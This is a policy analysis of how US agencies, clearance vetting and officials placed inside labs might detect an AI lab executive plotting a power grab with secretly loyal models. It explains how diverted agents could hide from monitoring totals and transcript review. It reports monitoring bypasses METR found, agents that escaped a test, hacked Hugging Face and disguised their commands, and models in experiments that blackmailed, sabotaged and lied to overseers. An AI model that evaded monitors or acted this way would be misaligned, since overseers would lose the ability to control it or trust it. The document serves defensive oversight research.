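The NSA would see more if it were already helping the lab with security, as the June 2026 memorandum encourages, but the executive decides whether his company takes part and what visitors see. NSA staff who came to strengthen the lab's defences might notice an unusually short list of permitted users, but they couldn't intercept the executive's calls to find out the reason for it. Under the White House order, the heads of intelligence agencies must report possible violations of certain federal criminal laws to the attorney general, but keeping a short list isn't a crime. If the FBI opened a case, the NSA could lend it experts.

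The Defense Department may conduct counterintelligence for its own components. It must also protect its information and property, and may investigate contractors to do so. If the lab had a defence contract, the department could ask how the lab handled the systems and information the contract covers. A facility clearance would add conditions. Neither would give the department a general right to inspect a model it hadn't bought.

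The Director of National Intelligence can receive almost any national security information that other agencies hold, but his own office may collect information only openly or from public sources. He could read a letter from the engineer and ask the company questions, but he couldn't secretly search its offices. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could test the model if the company offered it. Testing might reveal alarming capabilities, but it wouldn't show how the executive uses the model.

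The FBI could learn the most. Agents could open an assessment, interview the engineer and ask for documents. The company owns its access logs and internal messages, so a director or senior lawyer with authority over these records could give them to agents without a warrant. If that person refused, agents would need a subpoena or a warrant. A grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides on federal charges, can subpoena records before prosecutors have probable cause, but only if it is investigating a possible crime.

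So any agency would most likely find out from someone inside the company. If the executive had replaced most of his researchers with AI, as Forethought describes, there might be no engineer left to tell the agency.

### At what point would he have committed a crime?

Reserving the model is not in itself a federal crime. Companies often restrict new products, and planning a political campaign is lawful. If the executive gave the model's services to a candidate for federal office, he might break the law early on, because corporations may not give federal candidates money or anything else of value. This would justify an investigation, although prosecutors might treat it as a campaign finance problem and miss the larger plan.

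Fraud on the board would be hard to prove, because federal wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that depriving someone of information they need to make an economic decision is not enough. The executive's lie about safety testing deprives the directors of information, so prosecutors would probably have to argue that he was also stealing something of value, such as computing time. A separate offence covers the denial of "honest services", but since *Skilling v. United States* (2010) it has applied only to bribes and kickbacks. If the directors found out about the lie, they could dismiss him or sue him for breach of duty long before a prosecutor had a case.

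Computer intrusion has a clearer boundary. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation, or who use authorised access to reach parts of it that are closed to them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant did not break the act by looking up a number plate for money, because his job entitled him to use the database and his bad motive did not change that. An executive with permission to use his company's model is in much the same position. He would clearly commit a crime if he told the model to break into a politician's email, even if the attempt failed. A board resolution withdrawing his access would also help prosecutors, because he could no longer claim permission.

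He might instead do what *AI-Enabled Coups* describes and sell the government a model with a secret loyalty to him. This would very probably be fraud, because he would be taking public money under false pretences. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a case about a public works contractor, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors need not show that the victim lost money. The crime could come years before any attempt to seize power, but someone would have to discover the loyalty before prosecutors could charge him.

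Seditious conspiracy is the crime that most resembles a coup. Two or more people commit it when they agree to overthrow the government by force, or to use force to oppose its authority or prevent the execution of a law. It carries up to 20 years in prison. The agreement is the offence, so the police don't have to wait for violence. But a plot that relied on persuasion, blackmail or hidden control of software might not involve force until very late, if at all.

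The statute also requires an agreement between at least two people. An AI system is not a person in law, so an executive who used AI in place of every human helper might never make such an agreement. One person can commit the separate federal crime of inciting or engaging in a rebellion or insurrection, but by then the attempt would be under way.

### Powers that do not depend on a crime

The government can sometimes demand information or action from a company without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, so that the armed forces could get the steel, weapons and other goods they needed. It lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other orders, and direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it every few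 years.

The Defense Production Act's power to gather information is more useful against a secretive executive. The president may require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony where necessary or appropriate to administer the act. In 2023 President Biden used this power in an order requiring developers of the largest models to report their training plans, who owned and held the models' parameters, how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A new order could also require developers to report who may use unreleased models and for what. The lab might argue in court that a law about military supply doesn't entitle the government to those details. The penalty for wilfully refusing to report is at most a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, which wouldn't deter someone trying to take over the country.

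Export controls are narrower, because Congress designed them to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from foreign militaries and other dangerous users abroad. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends controlled technology overseas or reveals it to a foreign national inside the United States, and it can inspect records and issue subpoenas to enforce those rules. It works with prosecutors through a strike force that concentrates on "nation-state adversaries", according to the Department of Commerce's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*. These rules leave an American executive free to use his company's model at home. They might even help him, because many AI researchers are foreign nationals, and a rule that kept them away from the model would give him a lawful reason to exclude people who could witness what he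 was doing.

Contracts can be more precise. A government that buys a lab's models could insist on audits, access records and prompt notice of any change to who may use the strongest systems. If the lab broke these terms, officials could withhold payment, end the contract or, in serious cases, bar the company from future government work. But contract law is meant to ensure that the government gets what it pays for, so the lab would have to agree to any terms about models the government doesn't buy. A lab with plenty of private customers could refuse.

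Another advantage of reports and contracts is that they can bring forward the moment a crime occurs. Knowingly lying to the government about something that matters to its work is a federal crime. An executive who lies to his board about why he is holding back a model may be committing no federal crime. If he had to certify to the government every few months who used the company's most capable model, and for what broad purposes, a knowingly false answer would be an offence that the FBI could investigate immediately. Investigators wouldn't need to prove that he was planning a coup, but the rule would work only if somebody could check his answers.

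### The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force

Any criminal case would go to the Justice Department. Attorney General Todd Blanche created the department's Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum dated 13 October 2026, and the department announced it on 5 November. Unlike the intelligence directives, the memorandum covers domestic offenders. The National Law Review quotes its concern with "individual or corporate actors engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct" as well as foreign states and international criminal groups. An executive who had committed a federal crime would fit that description, even with no foreign ties.

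The task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases on AI, sorts out overlapping investigations and recommends which offences deserve priority. It will also write guidance on when to prosecute and how to judge a company's internal controls. Blanche or his designees, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, lead it. Its members come from the FBI, the solicitor general's office, a committee that advises the attorney general, and the divisions that handle national security, criminal, fraud, antitrust and civil cases.

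If the task force asks, prosecutors and other parts of the department should also report AI cases to it when an investigation begins and again before they file charges or settle, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. They may skip this if there is an imminent threat to public safety or a risk of losing evidence. The memorandum states that the process should not slow cases down. According to the National Law Review, the memorandum doesn't appear to require the task force's approval.

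In a case like the executive's, a fraud prosecutor might have a complaint about stolen computing time while the FBI had a report of hacking and antitrust lawyers were asking why the company had delayed a product. None of them would see a power grab in their own evidence. A task force that received information from all three might connect it and find people who understood the technology. The task force could also stop one office from accepting a small settlement while another was investigating something much worse.

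The danger is that notice of a case would also reach political appointees, possibly before investigators had secured the evidence. The attorney general already has authority over federal prosecutions, so the new rule mainly gives his office earlier information and more occasions to intervene. An administration that relied on the executive's company could let a case drag on, while one that disliked him could push a weak case forward or use the threat of one to get access to his models. The National Law Review expects the process to slow investigations despite the memorandum's wording. Defence lawyers will also have another place to make their case, the Review points out, and a powerful company would probably make good use of it.

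The task force is also the department's main contact with the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Since the task force will design the notification process, much depends on whether it allows case details to be shared with the White House force. In its *Fact Sheet on Todd Blanche's Devastating Leadership at the Justice Department*, Justice Connection, which openly opposes Blanche's leadership, expects little independence from him because he used to be Trump's defence lawyer and, in its view, still behaves as one. The fact sheet also says that more than 16,000 employees have left the department, including a quarter of its attorneys, which would make a difficult investigation harder even if nobody interfered.

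The department's other aims may also conflict with a prosecution. The task force is supposed to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", and it has absorbed an earlier AI task force. The department created that earlier one in January 2026 to fight state AI laws, according to CBS News's *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. State prosecutors don't answer to the U.S. attorney general and don't have to notify the task force. They could bring their own charges for fraud or computer crime, and a president cannot pardon anyone for a state offence. But they can enforce only state law, and unless the federal government agreed to help, they would have to investigate one of the most technically capable companies in the world without the FBI's resources.

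## Would security clearances stop an ambitious executive?

Clearances would probably not stop a chief executive who wanted to seize power, although they might catch some of the people whose help he needed. The American system exists to keep government secrets from foreign spies and from people who are careless, dishonest or easy to blackmail. An ambitious executive with a clean record may be none of these. If investigators became suspicious of him, they could take away his access to classified information, but his company's unreleased model usually isn't classified.

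### From questionnaire to continuous vetting

Only an agency, or a company that does classified work, can put someone forward for a personnel clearance, and only if the person's job requires it. Applicants fill in Standard Form 86, which is more than 100 pages long and covers their homes and jobs over about the past ten years, their relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use, arrests, mental health and any links to violent groups. Knowingly giving a false answer is a federal crime. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators also check records, interview the applicant and talk to colleagues, neighbours and former spouses.

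An official called an adjudicator then judges the results against thirteen guidelines. These cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, preference for a foreign country, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. Each guideline lists warning signs and circumstances that may excuse them, so an old debt or a youthful arrest doesn't necessarily disqualify an applicant. The adjudicator considers the applicant's life as a whole, but must resolve any remaining doubt against the applicant.

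The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five to ten years. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records and alert an analyst when something changes. Clearance holders must also report events such as arrests and foreign travel. Agencies monitor activity on classified networks too, but a lab's staff do most of their work on company computers, which the government doesn't monitor.

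### A recorder in OpenAI's conference room

An arrest at OpenAI in October 2026 involved much the kind of insider this system is meant to find. In the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined the company in July 2025, hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found the device concealed in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television. Its contents were encrypted, and the company determined that it had been installed about two days earlier. Executives often used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with the government. Alfozan was not authorised to attend those meetings, but cameras had recorded him near the room on several dates.

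The room itself had no camera until OpenAI found the device and added one, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). On 5 October Alfozan went in and looked behind the television. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that security staff found a similar recorder that day in a bag he had left unattended. The complaint also describes prompts about building and hiding a recorder, sent from a chatbot account associated with his spouse. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

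The evidence of foreign involvement is less clear. In a court filing described in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors alleged that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI project, and that he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh. They left open whether he wanted to make money, help a foreign government or both. His lawyer disputed that he was a flight risk and pointed out that he had an interview for American citizenship in November.

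By late November, prosecutors said they were not aware of any evidence that the engineer had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. But one prosecutor told the court that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. The judge released him on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" for the moment. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton had earlier cited the case as a warning about espionage, though Asianet Newsable noted that he didn't call it state-sponsored.

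If the allegations are true, a clearance investigation might have helped. Investigators would have asked about foreign contacts, and the guideline on foreign influence covers this sort of relationship. But Alfozan was a permanent resident, as Mint's *AI national security threat* reports, so he couldn't have held an ordinary clearance. He also had no permission to enter the room, and OpenAI found the recorder through its own security work.

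Ordinary restrictions on access might have been more useful, researchers argued in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026). Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told reporters much the same thing in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, saying that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI said it invests heavily in security, and one source said that in August it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on its security infrastructure. But a chief executive wouldn't need to hide a recorder, because he would already be in the meeting and could decide who else attended.

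### Which guideline would flag a loyal citizen who wants power?

The clearance guideline on allegiance comes closest to covering a power grab. Its warning signs include sedition and sympathy with people who use force, or "any other illegal or unconstitutional means", to overthrow or influence the government. An adjudicator with proof of a planned power grab could refuse a clearance, but the applicant is unlikely to supply that proof. On Standard Form 86, he must say whether he has ever engaged in activities designed to overthrow the government by force. He can truthfully answer no if he intends to rely on persuasion or hidden control of software. He can also do so if he hasn't begun plotting, and a chief executive may get his clearance years before he has a model worth misusing.

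Other guidelines might disqualify an ambitious executive indirectly. The personal conduct guideline covers dishonesty, repeated rule-breaking and misuse of an employer's resources, so an executive who lied to his board or secretly diverted computing power could fail on that ground. The guidelines on protected information and computer systems cover company secrets and unauthorised use of a network, but a chief executive often has authority to use his company's systems as he likes and to let others do the same. The psychological guideline mentions manipulative, deceitful and exploitative behaviour, but adjudicators may struggle to tell a would-be usurper from a ruthless manager.

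Disputes about honesty at the top of a company are hard for outsiders to settle. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, it said he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and a law firm that reviewed the episode concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. Nothing in the episode suggests a power grab, but a clearance adjudicator would have had to choose between two accounts from people who knew the company better than any investigator.

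None of the thirteen guidelines covers ambition. Adding one would be risky, because ambition is common among company founders and politicians, and officials could use the new guideline against anyone whose plans they disliked.

### Why a good screen would still flag mostly honest people

Suppose, for illustration, that the government vets 5,000 people at the labs and that 5 of them intend to abuse their access. If the screening catches half of the 5 and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest, it would produce about 100 false flags and 2 or 3 true ones. Only about one flag in 41 would be correct, and 2 or 3 of the 5 would still pass.

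| Illustrative screen for 5,000 staff | Dangerous people caught (of 5) | Honest people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches half, wrongly flags 2% | 2 or 3 | about 100 | about 1 in 41 |
| Catches all, wrongly flags 2% | 5 | about 100 | about 1 in 21 |
| Catches half, wrongly flags 0.2% | 2 or 3 | about 10 | about 1 in 5 |

Most of the people a screen flagged would be honest, because honest people so heavily outnumber dangerous ones. Even if the screen missed no dangerous people, about twenty of every twenty-one flags would be wrong. Reducing false flags helps more than catching every dangerous person, but investigators would need warning signs that hardly any honest people share. Repeated screening adds errors. If the same screen ran every year and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 480 honest people at least once in five years. The real number would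 probably be lower, since a screen tends to flag the same people each time.

Nobody knows the true figures for AI companies, because researchers have no large group of executives who tried to seize power with AI on which to test a screening method. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, made a similar calculation about lie detectors in 2003. It estimated that if 10 of 10,000 employees were spies, a test sensitive enough to catch 8 of them would also flag almost 1,600 innocent people.

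A hundred flags would be manageable if each led only to a closer look. But if a lab automatically removed everyone flagged, it would lose experienced engineers, perhaps including some of those most willing to question an odd order.

People who pass vetting also need monitoring. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) describes several insiders who misused their authorised access to secrets. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, gave counterintelligence secrets to Moscow, and Ana Montes spied for Cuba while she was the Defense Intelligence Agency's senior Cuba analyst. Both held clearances. These cases show that a clearance is weak evidence of what someone will do later, but not that vetting is useless, because nobody can count the people it deterred.

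### The executive who appoints the insider threat official

Each lab has only a few leaders, so the government could investigate all of them thoroughly. It is much less clear what the government could do with the results.

A company gets a facility clearance only if an agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it for classified work. DCSA, the Defense Department agency that inspects such companies, then examines its ownership, foreign ties and management. The senior management official (usually the chief executive), the facility security officer and the senior official for the insider threat programme must hold personnel clearances at the same level as the facility. Other directors and officers must get clearances, or the company must formally exclude them from classified information. If foreigners own or influence the company, the government may also require approved directors and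 a security committee.

The insider threat official is supposed to look for employees, including the chief executive, who might misuse their access to classified information. But the senior management official, who in most companies is the chief executive, appoints the insider threat official. The chief executive can usually dismiss the insider threat official too.

The company must send DCSA adverse information about its cleared staff and tell the FBI about suspected spying, sabotage, terrorism or subversive activities at its premises. A domestic plot could count as subversive activity even without any foreign involvement. But someone in the company has to make the report, and an insider threat official who reported the chief executive would be risking his own job. DCSA's inspectors visit from time to time to check how the company protects classified information, but they have no general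 duty to ask who is using an unreleased commercial model.

Labs are also hiring their own counterintelligence experts. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports that Anthropic had hired 33 by mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. These experts may make it harder for a spy to copy a model, but they too work for the company's leaders.

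Suppose DCSA did learn enough to revoke the chief executive's clearance. Something similar happened in 1953 to William Greene, the general manager of a Maryland engineering firm. The Navy suspected him of communist associations and told the firm to keep him away from classified work. Nearly all of the firm's business came from the armed forces, so he had to leave. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour, because officials had no clear authority to take away his clearance without letting him confront his accusers.

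A frontier lab could resist more easily because it sells mostly to private customers. It could give up its classified contracts or move them to a subsidiary with separate, cleared managers. The chief executive would lose access to government secrets but could still use the company's best model.

The government might be reluctant to go even that far. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Axios report from April 2026 that the NSA was using Anthropic's model Mythos even though the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. Officials found the model too useful to give up. A chief executive whose systems ran military networks would have much more bargaining power, and he would have the most when a power grab became possible.

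Clearances would matter more if people needed one to use the most capable models at all. Congress could require this by law, or the government could require it in its contracts. Revoking an executive's clearance would then make his further use of those models unlawful or a breach of contract, but someone inside the company would still have to switch off his access.

### Waiting times, foreign researchers and AI agents

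In late 2024, a Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average. In less time, Claude went from leading hardly any of Anthropic's research and development to leading about a quarter of it. Agencies can grant interim clearances during an investigation, but these involve fewer checks. If a lab had to clear thousands of people at once, it would probably have to start with those who could change its strongest model or approve its use.

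Another serious drawback is that only American citizens can hold an ordinary clearance. Foreign nationals can occasionally get a limited authorisation, though not for Top Secret information. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, found that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had first degrees from Chinese universities, slightly more than the share with American ones. Some have since become citizens, but relatives abroad can make their clearance investigations slower and harder.

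The pressure to exclude foreigners comes partly from real thefts. Prosecutors accused a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of taking AI trade secrets while secretly working for two companies based in China (Department of Justice, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*). Mint reports that a former Google engineer was convicted in such a case in January 2026. Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, argues that foreign nationals in AI companies could expose sensitive information, and that the industry has far fewer federal safeguards than other industries. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) prefer vetting each person according to the risk they pose, so that labs can keep recruiting the world's best researchers.

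Their approach suits the threat from company insiders better. Citizenship reveals almost nothing about whether someone wants to take power in America, and an American chief executive would easily meet a citizenship requirement. Like export controls, a strict citizenship rule could even help him by keeping foreign witnesses away from his model. The need-to-know rule would also give him a reason to exclude many of his American staff.

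AI agents don't go through this system. Pistillo and colleagues describe an insider as someone with authorised access who damages national security, whether deliberately or not. AI models now have such access on some of the Defense Department's classified networks. In experiments, models have blackmailed people, sabotaged tasks, lied to their overseers and secretly used forbidden tools. Pistillo and colleagues caution that models may not behave this way outside tests designed to provoke them. But most insider threat rules apply only to "a person" or "personnel", so an AI agent can do a cleared engineer's work without comparable vetting.

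Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test each model in the setting where it will be used, monitor it continuously and limit the harm it could do if it got past both checks. They also want agencies to decide in advance which behaviour should lead them to revoke a model's access. These measures could help an agency that uses a lab's models, but they are aimed at AI that departs from its makers' intentions, and a secretly loyal model might do what one of its makers intended.

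A background investigation would also have to work differently for an AI system, which has no debts, relatives or former neighbours. The nearest equivalent would be a review of the data and instructions that shaped the model, and of everyone who changed them. The lab holds those records, so if the chief executive ordered the secret loyalty, he might also control what the investigators see. With thousands of AI agents at work in a single lab, a government could vet every human employee and still know very little about who or what was doing the research.

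### Clearances as a political weapon

Officials can take clearances away from their opponents. The best-known example is J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, which he advised, suspended his clearance after a former congressional aide accused him of being a Soviet agent. The charges also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A hearing board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission upheld that decision four to one in June 1954, a day before his contract expired.

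The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was a personal enemy of Oppenheimer and received FBI reports on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. Losing the clearance ended Oppenheimer's role in government nuclear policy. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

Courts today give limited help to people who lose clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a labourer at a submarine base had lost his job because the Navy refused him a clearance over his criminal record. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review whether the Navy had judged him correctly. The Court said nobody has a right to a clearance, and that predicting who might betray secrets is a job for the executive branch. It left room for Congress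 to allow such review. Judges can still hear some constitutional claims, such as that officials punished someone for his speech, but they are reluctant to question a prediction about risk.

In April 2025 President Trump used his power over security clearances against people at a private company. Chris Krebs had run the government's civilian cyber defence agency during the 2020 election and had publicly rejected claims that the vote was rigged. Trump ordered agencies to revoke Krebs's clearance and suspend those held by people at organisations associated with him, including his employer, the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne. He also ordered an investigation of Krebs's time in government. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned within a week, saying he wanted to fight the order without involving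 the company.

Trump also suspended clearances at several law firms that had represented his opponents or employed his critics. Four of the firms sued, and in 2025 district judges ruled for all of them, mainly because the orders punished protected speech and legal work. The government appealed. These rulings show that *Egan* doesn't protect every clearance decision. But to challenge one, a company must be willing to sue the government, perhaps while also seeking contracts and permits from it.

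SentinelOne could manage with ten fewer clearances, but a lab whose entire research staff needed clearances might not cope with losing them. A president could halt the lab's work by suspending all its clearances, or choose its leaders by refusing clearances to every other candidate. Requiring a clearance for access to the strongest models would give the government more power over a dangerous executive, but also over an honest one who refused an improper order.

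### What defenders of vetting say

Vetting could hinder a chief executive who is plotting a power grab even if it doesn't reveal his intentions. As long as labs still employ many people, he needs some of them to alter a model, disable a monitor or keep quiet. Vetting may remove a few likely accomplices. It also makes approaching the others riskier, because clearance holders learn what to report and to whom. This protection weakens as AI replaces staff, so it is worth most in the next few years.

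They can also reply that false flags do little harm compared with a successful power grab, if investigators only interview the hundred people flagged and check their access records. Investigators may be able to prove a lie on the questionnaire, for instance about a secret payment, long before they can prove a plot. And an ambitious executive might accept money or help from a foreign state, which is what the existing system is best at detecting.

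Political abuse is a harder objection to answer. After Greene's case, President Eisenhower gave contractors' employees a right to written reasons and a hearing, and most disputes still go through a similar process. But Krebs lost his clearance without first going through one. Congress could require a hearing before an independent judge, even when the president orders the revocation, although a president would probably argue that such a law intrudes on his constitutional powers.

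Some of the weaknesses at the top of a company would be easier to fix. The government could require independent directors to appoint the insider threat official, and bar the chief executive from dismissing that person without telling DCSA. The official would also need to see who uses the company's most capable models, including the unclassified ones, and the current rules don't guarantee that.

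## What could officials placed inside a lab see and do?

An official placed inside a lab could learn things that a background check would not reveal, such as who is using an unreleased model and what the company will train next. How much the official could see and do would depend on the terms of the posting. The terms might let the official read every log but not stop anything, or require the official's reports to go to the executive under suspicion.

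In late 2026, two arrangements came closest to placing officials inside a lab. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to host outside evaluators, but these are private researchers who mainly check how the AI behaves. In foreign-owned companies that handle sensitive work, the government has for decades approved directors and monitors whose job is to restrain the people in control.

### Logs, computing power, training records and models

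Usage logs record which accounts use a model, when and how heavily. They are the most direct evidence of exclusive access, because they would show how few people were using the company's strongest model. To find out why, the official would have to see at least some of what they asked it to do.

Records of computing power show how many AI agents are running and on which projects. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that labs share information about how they use their computing power. These records could expose a large number of agents secretly designing weapons or building a secret loyalty into the next model. They would be much less useful against an executive who only wanted political advice, since a few agents could provide it.

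A secret loyalty is easiest to see while someone is building it into a model. To catch it, an official would need the training data, the code, a list of the changes to each training run and the names of the people who approved them. The same records would help with an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader, because the official could compare the company's published rules on whom its models obey with the instructions it actually used in training.

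Testing unreleased models would show officials whether the company was hiding a large jump in capability. But even a careful audit may miss a secret loyalty, so officials would also need to know a model's history.

The fullest discussion of such access, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), is about private evaluators. It proposes that they see what an employee doing similar risk assessments would see. The company would have to give a specific reason for refusing anything else they asked for. The paper concentrates on whether the lab can monitor its AI agents, contain them and keep them aligned with its intentions. An official looking for a power grab would also have to examine agents that do exactly what an executive tells them.

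A company can agree to all this by contract. If Congress imposed it, the company might object that an official who reads its records on demand is carrying out a search. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show the police their guest registers on the spot, because owners had no chance to contest a demand before complying. The Court allows more intrusive inspections in closely regulated industries, but said it had recognised only four: alcohol, firearms, mining and junkyards. A law for AI labs might have to let a company challenge some demands before a neutral decision-maker, and forbid it to alter the records until the challenge is decided.

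### Three hundred agents out of thirty thousand

Suppose a lab runs about 30,000 agents at once, as Anthropic does, and an executive diverts 1 per cent of them to a private project. If those 300 agents ran around the clock, they would work 7,200 hours a day, as many as 900 people on eight-hour shifts. An hour of an agent's work may be worth more or less than an hour of a person's, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.

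The official probably wouldn't notice this in the totals. If the number of active agents rises and falls by 5 per cent from day to day, a change of 1 per cent wouldn't stand out from the ordinary variation.

Reading the agents' transcripts could also miss the diverted agents if people read only about 50 flagged transcripts a week, as at Anthropic. If the diverted agents produced 1 per cent of the flags and reviewers picked transcripts at random, the chance of seeing at least one of theirs would be about 40 per cent in a week (1 − 0.99^50) and about 87 per cent over four weeks. The reviewer would still have to recognise the transcript as suspicious. Monitors mostly look for agents that break their instructions, and these agents would be following theirs, so they might raise few flags.

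A better method is for the official to add up the hours that approved projects account for and compare the total with the hours the platform supplied. The missing 7,200 hours would appear either as a gap or as a project that nobody could explain.

| Record | What it would show about the 300 agents | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform log | Who started them, when, and under which project | Platform administrators, or agents with their permissions |
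| Project budget | Whether anyone had approved the work | The executive, by approving a false project |
| Model access log | Which model they used | Security staff who control permissions |
| Agent transcripts | What they did | Staff who set the monitoring rules, and sometimes the agents |
| Code and training history | Whether they changed the next model | Administrators of the code and training systems |
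| Cloud provider's bill or power meter | The total computing power used, but not its purpose | The provider, or the lab if it owns the data centre |

The easiest way to defeat this check would be to give the project a dull name and an official budget, so that all the totals agreed. To catch this, the official would have to ask what the project had produced and talk to the people supposedly working on it.

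Outside researchers have already found serious gaps in the labs' records. In March 2026, a researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing one setting made agents' activity appear to come from somewhere else, making it much less likely to be monitored. The system also missed work done by agents that other agents had started.

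CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that only about 75 to 94 per cent of internal activity at OpenAI by agents using its stronger models was eligible for monitoring. A diversion of 1 per cent would be easy to hide in the remaining 6 to 25 per cent. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1 per cent of traffic went unmonitored, though the two figures may not count the same activity. METR also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but METR hadn't checked the fixes.

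Agents can falsify records themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated and estimated that about 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. They also found that agents disguising their commands had affected roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed. Those agents weren't working for an executive, but an executive's agents could use the same tricks.

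One defence would be to copy every log, as the system writes it, to storage outside the executive's control. An administrator could still turn off logging or mislabel a project, but couldn't secretly change earlier entries.

### What should the official be able to stop?

An official who can only observe must persuade someone else to act. That may be enough if the plot is slow and the board is independent. To guard against a model with a secret loyalty, the official would do better with a veto over a few important steps, such as letting a new model help build its successor or delivering it to the armed forces. After either step, the model may spread its loyalty to systems the lab no longer controls.

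To counter exclusive access to a finished model, an official would need to suspend a particular person's access or require the lab to give other people the same capability, since pausing a training run would not help. Against an AI workforce loyal to one leader, the useful power is a veto over changes to the rules on whom the models obey.

Stopping work over a false alarm would be expensive. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident caused great cost and delay to its research, so a lab would resist letting one official stop work on a suspicion. A possible compromise is to let the official order a pause of a few days, which would end unless a judge or an independent board renewed it. Someone other than the executive would also have to be able to carry out the pause, since the official is unlikely to know which systems to turn off.

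### Appointment, pay, length of posting and reporting

The chief executive shouldn't be able to choose, pay or remove the official. The government could collect a fee from all the labs and pay the official itself, much as it uses fees from national banks to pay their federal examiners. The lab might still have some say in who the government sends. Charnock and colleagues note that countries must consent to each inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to protect industrial secrets.

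But an official whom the president can dismiss at will is poorly placed to expose a plot that involves the president. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive branch. Congress could, for example, send a second official from a congressional office, with access to the same records. That would help expose government insiders who were using the posting to get exclusive access for themselves.

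Short visits work well for checking one model or one safeguard. They work much less well against an executive who plans to pass a secret loyalty down through several generations of models, because the executive can wait until the visitors leave. Exclusive access may also begin and end within weeks. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work continuously because monitoring systems change too fast for periodic inspections. The drawback of a permanent posting is that the official gets to know the staff very well.

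The paper's plan for reporting problems suits honest companies but can fail against a dishonest leader. A senior employee responsible for safety would review the evaluators' findings, and serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body. Particularly serious cases would go to a government body if other methods had failed. That order makes sense if an AI agent has escaped its restrictions. But if the findings concern the chief executive, the first report might give him time to delete evidence. An official would need permission to bypass the company and report directly to investigators.

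### Directors who restrain a foreign owner

The Defense Department already puts government-approved people between some companies and their lawful owners. If a foreign company owns an American defence contractor, its control might give it access to classified work. The department doesn't have to show that the owner has done anything wrong before requiring an agreement that limits that control.

Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner keeps seats on the contractor's board, but outside directors must outnumber the owner's representatives. The outside directors are American citizens with clearances and no earlier ties to either company. The company usually nominates and pays them, and the department approves them. Together with cleared officers who sit on the board, they form a government security committee, which oversees the protection of classified and export-controlled information.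 They can refuse visits and restrict communications between the contractor and its owner. Each has a vote on the board, but they have no general veto over business decisions.

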